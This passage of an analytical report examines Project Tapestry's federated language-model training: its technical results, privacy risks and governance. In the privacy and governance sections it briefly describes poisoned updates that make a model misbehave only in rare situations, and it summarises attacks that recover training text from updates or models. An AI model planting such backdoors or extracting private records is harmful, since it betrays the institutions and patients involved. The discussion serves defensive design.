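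Alternatively, the coordinator can merge each update as soon as it arrives (asynchronous training). This keeps all the chips busy, but a slow site's update is out of date when it arrives, because updates from other sites have changed the shared weights in the meantime. *Asynchronous Local-SGD Training for Language Modeling* (Liu et al., 2024) found that simple asynchronous training needed more updates than synchronous training to reach the same quality. The outer optimiser's momentum made this worse because it kept moving the weights in outdated directions. Applying the momentum less often and matching each worker's number of steps to its speed largely fixed the problem.

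Pluralis' *Efficient Asynchronous Low-Bandwidth Training on Heterogenous GPUs* supports matching each chip's number of training steps to its speed. In the company's tests with four unequal chips, this improved every asynchronous method it tried, and all of them clearly beat synchronous DiLoCo. However, Pluralis developed one of those methods itself, and a four-chip test is far smaller than a network of forty national computing centres. Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo* run is closer to a consortium's situation because it can combine different generations of Google's chips and continue when some of them fail.

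None of these experiments adequately tests unequal hardware and different data together, and the combination is worse than either problem alone. When every site has the same kind of text, the model loses little from one slow site because the others train on similar material. But if the slow site is the only one with Khmer text, the shared model learns less Khmer whenever that site's updates arrive late or are discarded.

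### What happened in Tapestry's first runs

On 10 September 2026 the AI Alliance published *Our First Milestone for Project Tapestry*, about the training runs that BharatGen, Monash University and the sites in Sydney and Virginia completed on 1 September. The two proofs of concept seem to have linked the sites in pairs, since the AI Alliance's summary refers to a site's "peer" and the next stage is to go from two nodes to many. The summary also describes the Indian site merging updates from its Australian peer, so the sites may have exchanged updates directly, without the central core that the full design requires. It gives the three main findings about training but not the size of the model, the training text, the measure of quality or a comparison with a model trained at a single site.

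Halving the number of merges between sites, with total training held constant, left the result "about a third worse". Douillard and colleagues had found a far smaller effect. When they merged every 1,000 steps instead of every 50, a 20-fold reduction, perplexity rose by only 2.9 per cent.

The two figures may not measure the same thing. If Tapestry's perplexity rose by a third, its loss rose by about 0.29, which is a serious deterioration but not a collapse. If the loss itself rose by a third, say from 3 to 4, then perplexity rose from about 20 to about 55, and the model became much worse at predicting text. If the figure comes from some other test, a change of a third could be minor or severe, depending on the test.

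If the effect was as large as it sounds, it has several possible explanations. The runs may have been so short that they included only a handful of merges, so losing half of them mattered a great deal. The sites' data may have differed enough to cause drift, as in the example with one weight. The team may also have used outer optimiser settings that suited frequent merging and never adjusted them. The first explanation would hardly matter for a long training run, but drift would threaten the whole design. The consortium could distinguish these two explanations cheaply by repeating the run with the sites' data mixed together, using data it was free to copy.

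The finding about unequal hardware is easier to interpret. The Indian site had more chips and a better network connection than the Australian one, finished its data first, and merged only a couple of the Australian site's updates. Suppose both sites had the same amount of text, India needed 10 hours to process it and Australia 50, and each sent an update after every tenth of its work. Australia would send its first update after 5 hours and its second after 10, as India was finishing. The Indian model would learn almost nothing from Australia, while Australia could use all ten of India's updates.

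In such a case the Indian site has trained more or less alone, even though the software worked as designed. The Alliance rightly concludes that differences in hardware determine how much sites learn from each other. Matching the number of training steps to each site's speed would be an obvious thing to try.

Finally, local training survived disconnections. When a peer dropped out, the other site carried on with the latest update it had, and no site waited for another beyond a set limit. This matters because connections between continents fail and institutions have to take machines offline for maintenance. Douillard and colleagues found that when each DiLoCo worker had a 50 per cent chance of failing to deliver its update in any round, perplexity was only 2.1 per cent worse. But their workers failed at random and soon returned. If a site is offline for a week, the model gets no training on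 that site's language during that time, and the site's weights will have drifted further from the others' when it returns.

The Alliance deserves credit for publishing results that were unfavourable to its design. The runs were a worthwhile engineering test because they showed that systems at institutions in different countries could exchange weights and recover from failures, and they exposed a scheduling problem before anyone had spent much money. They do not show that federated training matches ordinary training, because the published findings include no ordinary run for comparison. The poor results also do not show that federated training will fail at a larger scale. Charles and colleagues found that separate training harms the performance of small models most, so a large model might do better with the same number of merges.

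### An experiment that would settle the claim

To find out whether training at separate sites produces a worse model, researchers need to train on the same data both at separate sites and in one data centre. Private records have to stay at their sites, but researchers could use public text instead. They could give one site only Hindi text, another only Vietnamese, a third only scientific papers and a fourth only computer code, then train a second model on all four collections in one data centre.

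Apertus would be a good starting model. Its smaller version has 8 billion weights, close to the largest size at which Charles and colleagues made a careful comparison, and its training data are documented, so researchers could check that the test passages were new to it. Starting from that model each time, and using the same total amount of text and computing except when a site trains alone, they would compare:

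| Training run | What the comparison would reveal |
|---|---|
| One data centre trains on all the text, combining corrections after every step | The standard that the Alliance claims to match |
| Four sites train on random samples of all the text and merge every 500 steps | The cost of merging rarely |
| Four sites train only on their own kind of text and merge every 500 steps | The added cost of having different data |
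| Each site trains alone on its own text | Whether a member gains anything by joining |
| Four sites train specialists alone, and a router combines them at the end | Whether repeated merging is worth the trouble |

The researchers should repeat the run with different data at several merging frequencies, and again with one site four times slower than the others. They should also report the loss separately for each kind of text, because the average could be excellent even if the model got worse at Vietnamese, which would give the Vietnamese member good reason to leave. Before starting, they should say what counts as a match, for instance a loss within 1 per cent of the data centre's on every kind of text.

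This is well within the consortium's means. Training 8 billion weights on 100 billion tokens takes about two days on 64 of Nvidia's H100 chips at ordinary efficiency, so twenty such runs would take less than two months. If the federated model performed about as well as the one trained in a single data centre, the consortium could repeat the most important comparisons at 70 billion weights to see whether the gap grew or shrank.

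Project Tapestry's plans leave room to test whether separate sites can train a model as well as one data centre. The AI Alliance's group on training the base model still lists how large the first credible experiment must be as an open question, and it has yet to break down its research on unequal, distant sites into specific tasks. According to the AI Alliance's technical website, another provisional group will define what evidence the project must produce before anyone accepts a claim about its models' capability. That group should first ask for a matched comparison with ordinary training.

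The consortium would then need to find out whether the members' private data make the base model better, which it cannot learn from experiments with public text. Each owner could keep some of its records out of training and use them at its own site to test the shared model before and after every merge. If the model improved on the Indian site's records after a merge that included only Australian and Vietnamese updates, India would have gained something it could not have got from its own data.

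## Whether keeping data at home keeps it under control

Institutions will train a shared model on their private records only if they can keep control of those records. The AI Alliance promises Project Tapestry's members "guaranteed data residency", meaning the records stay on their owners' computers. But training leaves traces of the records in the weights, which members do share. A hospital that trains on discharge letters needs to know whether someone at the core could recover a letter from the update it sends, and whether an outsider could get the finished model to repeat one.

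According to the AI Alliance, Wampler told the New York meeting in June that stopping the model from memorising private data was one of the hard parts of the design.

### Recovering text from an update

An update depends on the text that produced it, and sometimes it reveals that text. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, $z_t$. In a single training step on $T$ tokens, the correction to one layer's weights is

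$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t\, g_t^{\top}$$

where $g_t$ depends on how wrong the model's predictions were. With only one token, every column of $G$ is a multiple of $z_1$, so anyone who has $G$ can work out which token it was. With a few dozen tokens, the columns are mixtures of a few dozen lists, and an attacker can test which tokens would fit. Once the batch has as many tokens as there are numbers in each list, almost any token fits and the clue disappears.

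*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) used this clue to reconstruct text from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. When the model trained on eight 16-token passages at once, the reconstructions scored 92 per cent for overlap with the original tokens. Adding random noise that barely affected the model's accuracy cut this score to 19 per cent, but with a single passage the same noise left it at 71 per cent.

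The largest batch that Kalikman and colleagues tried on this model had 128 tokens, but real pretraining uses far larger batches. The public model behind FlexOlmo, a system of separately trained specialists, represents each token as 4,096 numbers and trained on 4 million tokens per step.

Project Tapestry's sites would also take hundreds or thousands of steps before sending anything. If a site takes $H$ steps with step size $\eta$, its update in the simplest case is

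$$\Delta = -\eta \sum_{\tau=0}^{H-1} \nabla L(w_\tau)$$

The core knows the weights at the start and the end but none of those in between. *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (2026) explains that an attack designed for one training step fits the update less well as the number of steps grows. *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (2022) also describes reconstruction as substantially harder after many local steps. Long local training therefore helps against this kind of attack, although it can make the shared model worse when sites have different data.

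Reconstructing a discharge letter from one of Tapestry's planned updates looks very difficult today. But attacks are improving, and *SOMP* (2026) reports its largest gains with long passages and larger batches, where earlier methods did worst.

### Getting a model to repeat its training text

An easier attack is for the core to add a site's update to the base model, which it already holds, and so obtain the model that the site trained. It can then give that model the opening words of a discharge letter and see how it continues. Longer local training probably makes this attack more effective, because the model trains on more of one hospital's text before merging dilutes it.

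Language models memorise some of their training data. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from its opening words. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1 and 10 per cent of training sequences, and adds that repetition makes memorisation more likely. A discharge letter normally appears only once, which lowers the risk, but a patient's name and diagnosis may recur in dozens of letters.

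Federated training does not clearly reduce the risk that a model will reproduce its training data. In *Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2025), Udsa, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues tuned a model with 3 billion weights on data from three participants. They prompted it with the openings of training texts and counted continuations that matched the training data, including paraphrases. On question answering, 2.9 per cent of prompts produced a match after federated training and 2.2 per cent after training on pooled data. On summarising, the federated rate was slightly lower, at 0.4 per cent against 0.6.

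Udsa and colleagues also tried FedProx, one of the methods Project Tapestry lists for keeping the sites' models from diverging. On question answering, the rate at which prompts drew out text from the same participant rose from 1.5 to 3.7 per cent. A consortium that adopts FedProx to improve its merges should therefore measure memorisation again.

*Simple Yet Effective* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much more alarming figure from a simulation in which five institutions tuned a shared model on Chinese legal documents. One institution used its own documents to write prompts and recovered up to 56.6 per cent of the personal details, such as names, addresses and birthdays, that appeared only in another institution's data. This took about three million different prompts, each tried 15 times.

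Most of the recovered details did not come from the federated tuning. When Hu and colleagues gave one of the models the same kind of prompts before and after tuning, 4,611 details appeared both times, 554 only after tuning and 308 only before. The original developer may already have trained on some of these public documents, and with 45 million attempts, many birthdays will come up by chance. In a smaller test, masking the details before tuning reduced the recovery rate only from 22.9 to 22.7 per cent. The headline figure therefore greatly overstates what the institutions leaked to one another, although leaking even a few hundred real patients' details would be a serious breach.

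A fair test of memorisation has to measure how often a model produces similar text it has never seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) did this in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, using Wikipedia articles and a model whose training data are public. The model completed ten-token endings from unseen articles about 24 per cent as often as endings from its training data, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was good prediction. A hospital could run the same check by keeping some letters out of training. If the model completed the training letters no more often than the withheld ones, the hospital would have some reassurance but not proof, because a different prompt might still extract a training letter.

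Sites can also reduce memorisation by training a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. In *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025) found that this cut memorisation by a factor of up to ten in models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Project Tapestry plans to train the whole model at each site, so it would not get this benefit.

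### Hiding each update in a total

Secure aggregation reveals only the sum of the sites' updates to the core. Each pair of sites agrees on a secret random number, which one site adds to its update and the other subtracts. These numbers cancel when the core adds the updates together.

Suppose hospitals A, B and C want to change one weight by 5, 8 and 2, respectively. A and B share the secret number 40, A and C share 7, and B and C share 12.

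| Hospital | True change | What it sends |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 + 40 + 7 = 52 |
| B | 8 | 8 − 40 + 12 = −20 |
| C | 2 | 2 − 7 − 12 = −17 |
| Total | 15 | 15 |

The core gets the right total, but it cannot infer anything about A's change from 52. In practice the random numbers are far larger, and the sites do this for every weight.

With only A and B, secure aggregation would not protect them from each other. The total would be 13, so A could subtract its own 5 and learn that B's change was 8, and B could do the same to A. With three hospitals, A learns only that the other two changes add up to 10, but if A and B share their numbers, they can work out C's change. A site's update stays hidden from the other members only if at least one of them does not collude. The sites in Project Tapestry's September runs seem to have exchanged updates in pairs, so secure aggregation would not have hidden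 their updates from each other.

The core also has to wait until enough sites have finished a round, as GovTech Singapore's *Privacy and Security Controls* notes. This conflicts with asynchronous training, because if the core merges one site's update alone, that update isn't hidden in a total with updates from other sites.

Combining members' updates into a total also doesn't hide distinctive data. If only one member trains on Khmer hospital letters and the finished model repeats one, the source will be obvious. GovTech Singapore's guide lists leakage from the final model among the problems that secure aggregation does not solve.

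### What privacy noise guarantees and costs

To protect the finished model, a site can use differential privacy, a way of limiting how much any one record can affect the result. Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Protecting trained models in privacy preserving federated learning* (2024), a British government article, calls it the strongest known form of "output privacy". A training method $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible results,

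$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the less anyone can learn about whether a particular record was in the training data. With $\varepsilon = 2$, an outcome that has a 1 per cent chance without the record can have at most about a 7.4 per cent chance with it, since $e^2$ is about 7.4. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the factor is nearly 3,000, so the guarantee is very weak, although real attacks often reveal much less than the limit allows. The other number, $\delta$, is an extra allowance added to this limit and should be tiny.

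In each training step, the site limits how much any one record can change the weights, then adds random noise to the combined correction. If it does this on its own computers, the update is already protected when it leaves the site, and that protection carries over to every model built from it.

The strength of a differential privacy guarantee depends on what counts as one record. *VaultGemma* (2025), the report on a Google model with a billion weights, gives a guarantee of $\varepsilon \le 2$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. If a hospital used the same guarantee and a patient's history filled ten sequences, the limit for that patient could rise to $\varepsilon = 20$, which corresponds to a factor of $e^{20}$, or almost 500 million. The hospital would do better to treat all of a patient's data as one record, but this would require more noise.

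Google's team checked roughly a million samples and found no sign that VaultGemma had memorised any of them. However, the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. It scored 11 per cent on a general-knowledge quiz, while GPT-2, from 2019, scored 6 and Gemma 3 1B, a newer model trained without VaultGemma's privacy protection, scored 40. Other improvements in training probably explain some of the difference from Gemma 3.

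Google also processed about 530 million tokens in each step, because the same amount of noise harms training less when it is spread over a larger batch. A small hospital does not have nearly enough text for batches that large.

Adding the noise only when tuning a finished model has smaller drawbacks, but it can still prevent the model from learning what the private data were supposed to teach. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) describes tuning a model with 6 billion weights on Wikipedia articles that were newer than its original training data. The researchers then had the model write articles and measured what share of its claims the real articles supported.

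| Model | Supported claims, articles on AI (%) | Supported claims, articles on science (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Tuned without privacy noise | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

Most of the improvement disappeared even with these weak guarantees. The private models often predicted the text at least as well as the ordinary one, so a consortium that checked only prediction loss could miss the false statements. Ramesh and colleagues also found that a fact had to appear several times before a privately trained model learned it. A consortium could probably still teach a model Khmer grammar this way, since every page repeats it, but not the details of a rare disease mentioned in only three letters.

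The members of a consortium need not all accept the same loss of quality. *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) reports that protecting a site's entire contribution, and not just each record in it, reduces quality more when there are few sites. The paper proposes that each site protect its own records at a level it chooses. A library of out-of-copyright books might then add no noise, while a hospital might add a lot.

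### Reviewing and undoing an update

The maintainers' reviews and "rollback of individual deltas" described in the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry Workshop Report* both require access to individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. Keeping a history of every site's updates would also create a risk, because an attacker could examine it years later with better methods than exist today.

The consortium could compromise by revealing totals for small groups of sites. With forty sites in eight groups of five, reviewers could test the eight totals and reject one that made the model worse, but they would not know which one of the five sites was responsible. Regrouping the sites in later rounds would help to identify it, but would also gradually reveal more about every site's updates.

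Trusted hardware offers a better compromise if the members are willing to trust the chip's maker. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* describes trusted execution environments, which encrypt a program's memory and shield it even from the machine's operating system. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes using similar technology to protect users' requests and a model's weights while the model is running. The core could decrypt updates only inside such an environment, test each one, and release only the test scores and the merged model. The merged model could still repeat a memorised letter.

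Even with full access to the updates, subtracting an old one does not undo its effect on later training. Suppose the base model has a single weight, at 0, and a bad update moves it to 4. In the next round, a good site whose data favour a value of 10 trains from 4 and moves the weight halfway, to 7. The consortium discovers the mistake and subtracts 4, leaving the weight at 3. Without the bad update, the good site would have started at 0 and moved the weight to 5. The results differ because the size of the good site's change depended on its starting weight, which the bad update had altered.

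DiLoCo's momentum makes the problem worse by carrying each update forward into later rounds. With Douillard and colleagues' settings, an update's direct effect eventually adds up to seven times its share of the average (0.7 ÷ (1 − 0.9)). The consortium could calculate and subtract this direct effect, but it would have to repeat the training to work out how every other site would have changed the weights from a different starting point.

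### Careless and hostile members

Most bad updates will probably be accidents. A hospital might include the same letters a thousand times, or a faulty program might scramble the accents in Vietnamese text. A member, or somebody who has broken into its computers, could also deliberately train the model to misbehave in certain situations.

Robust merging methods limit the damage from updates that differ greatly from the rest. Suppose five sites propose changing a weight by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 50. The last site pulls the average up to 10.84, but the median (the middle value) is 1.1. Capping the size of each update would also help.

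These methods work best when honest sites send similar updates, but Project Tapestry's sites will have very different data. If only one of five sites has Khmer text, their changes to a weight that matters for Khmer might be 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 3. Taking the median gives 0.1, which discards most of what the consortium learned about Khmer. The calculation can't distinguish a harmful update from one that is unusual because it contains what the member was invited to contribute.

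A deliberately harmful update can also look ordinary. If it changes the model's behaviour only in rare situations, the model will still pass a general quality test, so the prototype's quality threshold won't block the update. Reviewers have a better chance of catching it if they test for specific kinds of misbehaviour and know who prepared the data. Secure aggregation makes it harder to guard against such updates because it hides the individual values needed to compute a median.

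### A module that its owner can withdraw

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), a project led by the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, avoids several of these problems by never merging the owners' weights. It starts from a public model with 7 billion weights. Each data owner copies this model and adds a second version of the parts that process each token separately. The owner trains only these new parts, together called an expert, on its own data and keeps the rest of the model fixed. Because every expert was trained alongside the same public model, the experts can later be used together without further joint training.

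Each owner also produces a short list of numbers describing the kind of text its expert handles. A router compares these lists with the text being processed to select the experts for each token. The full model uses four of its eight experts at a time.

Shi and colleagues compared a version with four experts with models that had unrestricted access to all the data:

| Model | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
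| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo, trained separately | 47.8 |
| Trained on all the data together, with the same computing | 46.3 |
| Trained on all the data together, with twice the computing | 51.5 |

Keeping the data apart had little downside at this scale. However, the "private" collections were stand-ins, such as news articles, computer code and Reddit posts, and nearly all of them seem to have been in English. A hospital's records in another language would be a harder test.

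An owner who wants to leave can ask the others to delete its expert. When Shi and colleagues removed the one trained on news, the model became worse at writing news but hardly changed on other tasks, because nobody else had trained on top of that expert. For the same reason, reviewers can test each expert separately and drop a bad one without repeating any training. But an owner who leaves still depends on others to delete their copies, and the consortium cannot recall any weights it has published.

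Experts can also leak their training data. Shi and colleagues took the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents and tried ten times to make each model reproduce the rest. A model trained only on that collection reproduced 1.6 per cent of the documents, and FlexOlmo reproduced 0.7 per cent. A model not trained on the collection reproduced 0.1 per cent, so part of the leakage is predictable text. The researchers advise owners of sensitive data to train their experts with differential privacy, which would bring back the loss of quality.

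Each expert also adds about 4.3 billion weights, so adding experts from forty owners would increase the model from 7 billion weights to nearly 180 billion. Project Tapestry could use both designs. It could merge updates trained on text that members do not mind sharing, and use hospital records only to train experts that the records' owners can withdraw.

### What the law requires

Local training can satisfy a law that requires health records to stay on computers within a country's borders, but other duties apply wherever the computers are. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a hospital needs a legal basis for training on patients' records even if it does so on its own premises. GovTech Singapore's guide says that secure aggregation does not remove the need for a data protection review.

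If model weights count as personal data, sending an update abroad could be an international transfer of patients' information. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models do not store personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a stricter view that December. It said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of anyone extracting those data is insignificant, and that regulators must judge this case by case. A hospital would have a much stronger case if it had tested its update for memorisation and added privacy noise than if it could say only that its files had never moved.

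Copyright creates a similar risk for libraries and publishers. In their study of books, Cooper and colleagues explain that a US court could treat a model that has memorised a work as an infringing copy and order its destruction. If a merged base model memorised one library's newspapers, every member could lose that model. With separate experts, the consortium might need to delete only the library's expert.

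## Who controls the shared model and the models built on it

Someone in the consortium has to decide whether to delete a library's expert module, whether to reject a hospital's update and how much Khmer text to train the next base model on. Project Tapestry promises its members a share in such decisions, but their share depends on institutions that the AI Alliance is still setting up. The project also promises that members will "fully own and control" their derivatives. Their control depends partly on licences and partly on whether tuning changes how a model behaves.

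### Which decision-making bodies exist

The AI Alliance said at the launch of Project Tapestry that a board of representatives from "major contributing organizations" would govern the project, but it did not define "major". An organisation could qualify by supplying chips, money, data or engineers, and a board of the largest chip owners would have very different members from a board of the largest data owners.

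In the operating model that the AI Alliance describes, contributions come from everywhere but technical integration is centralised. Whoever runs the core therefore carries out the merges and has a large say in when a new base model is ready. The parts of the governance are at very different stages:

| Part of the governance | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nonprofit host with its own board | Exists |
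| Steering committee to form the project | In the roadmap's first stage, which the Alliance marks as complete |
| Board of major contributors | Planned |
| Eight work groups, including one on governance | Provisional |
| Maintainers who review weight updates | Proposed |
| Quality threshold and cap on each member's influence | In the small prototype |
| Data rules that partners can sign | Draft requirements, version 0.1 |
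| Initial governance and legal entity | In the roadmap's current stage |

According to the AI Alliance, one of Project Tapestry's work groups is responsible for turning the project's principles into rules for decisions, contributions, certification and "anti-capture safeguards". Capture means that one member or sponsor gains the power to change the terms or withdraw the benefits for the others. The project keeps a governance document with its code, but a prospective member also needs to know who appoints the board, how many votes each organisation gets, what majority can change the licence and whether members can expel one another. None of this information is on the Alliance's main page about the project.

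An institution joins through a letter of intent, which is separate from membership of the AI Alliance's trade association. In June the AI Alliance said early contributors would help shape the project's governance. That is a good reason to join early, but it also means a handful of founders may write the rules for dozens of later members.

The AI Alliance's general rules fill some of the gaps. Every project must disclose who leads it, how it makes decisions and where its code, data and funding come from. In projects that the Alliance runs, decisions must be "community-driven". Project leaders handle daily matters, while the Alliance's boards control legal and financial matters and approve which projects join or leave. Tapestry could therefore be under two boards, its own and its host's. Its charter should specify what happens if the contributors vote to continue and the host wants to stop.

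### The host and the people who run it

The AI Alliance consists of two American nonprofits. The AI Alliance Community, which hosts Project Tapestry, is meant to be a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. The AI Alliance Association is a trade association under section 501(c)(6), which charges dues and lobbies for open-source AI. Joining the Community is free, but the AI Alliance expects members to contribute time, talent or other assets to at least one project or working group.

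The AI Alliance (2025) described the first of the two organisations as "a registered 501(c)(3)" when it announced them in June 2025. In November 2026, the application for tax-exempt recognition was still pending with the Internal Revenue Service, according to a notice on the AI Alliance's *Blogs* page. The organisation can operate as a nonprofit while it waits, but donors cannot yet be certain that their gifts are tax-deductible, which might delay a large donation. Charitable status would give members some protection, because a US charity has no shareholders who could take its profits, but it would not stop the directors from changing their strategy.

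The AI Alliance says the trade association can also raise money for Tapestry. The association's platinum members sit on a policy steering committee, and its gold members vote for that committee. These rights concern lobbying, so paying dues does not give a company a vote on the base model. But if most of Tapestry's money came through the association, the companies behind it could influence the model without a formal vote.

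IBM's formal role has shrunk. In 2025 its executive Anthony Annunziata co-chaired both boards with a representative from Meta, and the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page later listed him as the charity's only chairman. A newer version of the page lists no one from IBM on the charity's board and does not explain the change. The five remaining directors are Christopher Nguyen, Yann LeCun, Greg Lindahl of Common Crawl, Rebecca Weiss of the benchmarking organisation MLCommons, and Jose Plehn of the data company BrightQuery. IBM still has influence through its staff. At the Paris workshop in May, the AI Alliance listed Dean Wampler, who co-leads Tapestry's architecture, and Agata Ferretti, who heads the Alliance's work in Europe, as IBM employees.

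Nguyen is the project's chief architect, sits on the board of its host and runs Aitomatic, one of the five participants. If Aitomatic sought a contract from the host to operate the core, he would have a conflict of interest. There is no sign that he has misused his position, and young projects often depend on a few people who do several jobs. But BharatGen and Monash University, the two institutions that the Alliance names as participants in September's training runs, have nobody on the host's board. The host could easily require directors to stay out of decisions that affect their own employers.

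### Votes and reviews

The prototype's cap on influence limits how far one site's update can move the weights, but not how many votes the site's owner has, and the two can differ greatly.

Suppose a consortium has ten members. One sponsor supplies 40 per cent of the chips, and the other nine supply about 6.7 per cent each. If votes are proportional to chips, the sponsor needs only two allies for a majority, while its opponents need eight of the nine small members to agree. With one vote per member, the sponsor would need five allies, but it could still threaten to withdraw its chips.

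The consortium could require a majority on both counts for the most important decisions, such as changing the licence or the terms of leaving. The sponsor and two allies could then block a change but not impose one. This would make deadlock more likely, which seems acceptable for rules that should rarely change but would be a problem for routine decisions, such as choosing next month's training settings.

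Reviewers also have power over what the base model learns. Wampler's proposed maintainers could keep rejecting a Cambodian site's updates because the updates don't improve results on an English-language test, and the model would learn no Khmer even if nobody had voted to exclude the language. The site would need written reasons for the rejection and a way to appeal to reviewers from other institutions. The group on evaluation and certification could gain similar power because it is to define the evidence participants must produce for their claims about safety or cultural alignment to be accepted. If governments bought only certified models, the group's tests would determine which derivatives could be sold to them.

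### What a member keeps when it leaves

Nguyen calls one of Tapestry's main principles "anti-capture". He told the Paris workshop that members should not lose things because "somebody changed their business model or their strategy", and that the project should enforce sovereignty "through the architecture and not just policy".

The architecture gives each site some protection, because the site receives a complete copy of the base model at the start of each round and keeps its own data and derivatives. Nobody else can delete these as long as the site controls its own computers. Contributors are much better protected this way than in a network that gives each machine only a few layers of the model.

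But a member that leaves with version 4 will not receive version 5 unless the consortium also publishes it. It also loses its say in later versions, the help of the shared engineers and any chips the consortium was lending it, which were most of the reasons for joining. The architecture protects a member's access to the model it already has, but access to the next one depends on the people running the consortium. According to the Alliance's report on the workshop, Wampler's own talk made a similar point, that algorithmic safeguards are not enough and the operating model also has to prevent capture.

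The data held at the core are the biggest weakness. If twenty of forty sites fell out with the sponsor that runs the core and continued by themselves, they would have the weights, the public code and their own archives. Unless they had kept copies, they would lack the history of past updates and the momentum that the core had built up. They could rebuild the momentum within a few dozen rounds, but they would have no right to use newspapers that a library had licensed to the consortium for training at the core. The AI Alliance calls consortium-managed access to data a "structural advantage", but it would be an advantage over members who want to leave as well as over rival labs.

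The consortium could reduce this risk in its contracts. A library's licence could pass to a successor if enough members moved there together. A second institution, in another country, could hold copies of every base model and the records needed to continue training. The members could also practise a merge without the usual core. September's runs suggest this is feasible, since the sites seem to have exchanged updates directly. With these preparations, ten members could credibly threaten a sponsor that they would leave together, though one small member would still have little bargaining power alone.

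### What PyTorch and BigScience suggest

PyTorch, a widely used program for building neural networks, began as a Meta project. In September 2022 Meta transferred it to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. The founding board had members from AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia. The board handles business matters, while maintainers who hold their positions as individuals make the technical decisions. Competitors could then invest in PyTorch without worrying that Meta would change the terms.

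Project Tapestry could copy that separation between money and technical decisions. However, PyTorch's six founding board members were all large American technology companies, so a neutral foundation does not automatically give a ministry or a university a voice. PyTorch also had millions of lines of working code and many users before Meta handed it to a foundation. If its board behaved badly, competent programmers could copy the code and continue developing it, whereas a group that copied a frontier model's weights would need thousands of chips to improve them.

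BigScience is closer to Tapestry in purpose. Between 2021 and 2022, Hugging Face coordinated more than 1,000 researchers who built BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, and trained it on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. The model covered 46 human languages. Three or more participants fluent in another language could add it if they agreed to choose the sources and guide how the project processed them. This gave small groups real power over the shared model in return for work they were able to do.

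BigScience shared decisions among its participants while doing all the training in one place. Institutions that mainly want a say in the choice of languages could therefore do the same, if their data can legally move. Tapestry's design is necessary only for data that cannot be moved. BigScience did not pretrain a second generation of BLOOM, although users could keep the first. A government building services on a shared model would need some assurance that the consortium will still have staff and computers in five years.

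In a 2025 Linux Foundation survey on sovereign AI, most respondents considered open-source software and international collaboration important. The Linux Foundation's business is hosting collaborative projects, so its audience probably leans that way already. It is also much easier for a ministry to favour collaboration in general than to accept one vote in forty on a model it depends on.

### Licences for the base model and its derivatives

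Under the AI Alliance's general rules, models it manages carry the Apache 2.0 licence "at this time". These rules predate Tapestry, but they are the best available guide to how its weights will be licensed, and the project already uses Apache 2.0 for its code. The licence's copyright permission is perpetual and irrevocable, so a member that left would keep the right to use every version released under it.

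Apache 2.0 does not oblige anyone to publish a derivative. A health ministry could keep its adapted model secret, and IBM could sell a closed one. The Alliance lists the "right to create local derivatives" among the benefits of contributing, but under this licence non-members would have the same right as soon as the consortium published the weights. An institution that only wants a base model to adapt could therefore download it without contributing.

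The Alliance's boards can grant exceptions to the Apache 2.0 licence, for example because of concerns about safe use, so members who count on it should have it written into the charter. The outside model from which Tapestry starts must also allow this licence. Kimi K3's hosting conditions, for instance, would conflict with it.

Project Tapestry uses the Community Data License Agreement, Permissive 2.0, for contributed data. It lets recipients use, change and share the data, while contributors keep ownership. These terms suit a library's out-of-copyright books. Newspapers that the consortium may train on but not redistribute will need a separate agreement.

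The Alliance's general rules also bar confidential information from all Alliance projects, which is hard to reconcile with Tapestry's aim of learning from hospital records. Keeping the records at the hospital may satisfy the rule, unless somebody can recover a patient's details from the weight update. The rule seems intended to keep collaboration open and prevent competitors from trading secrets. The Alliance should write a different rule for Tapestry, because hospital lawyers could object to this one.

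### Placing a model on a map of values

A ministry that legally owns a model built on the shared one has little control over it if tuning does not change what the model does. One of Tapestry's main selling points is that members can adapt models to their own cultures. Vincent Caldeira, a chief technology officer at Red Hat who took part in the Paris workshop, explained the need for this in FutureCIO's *Tapestry, a potential solution to build culturally-diverse open models for APAC* (2026), citing a study in which most AI models clustered near North American values.

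Project Tapestry chose the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map as its measure. The map, named after the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, places each country by its people's average answers to the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular values and is based on questions about God, obedience in children, abortion, national pride and authority. The other runs from survival to self-expression and is based on questions about economic priorities, happiness, homosexuality, signing petitions and trust in other people.

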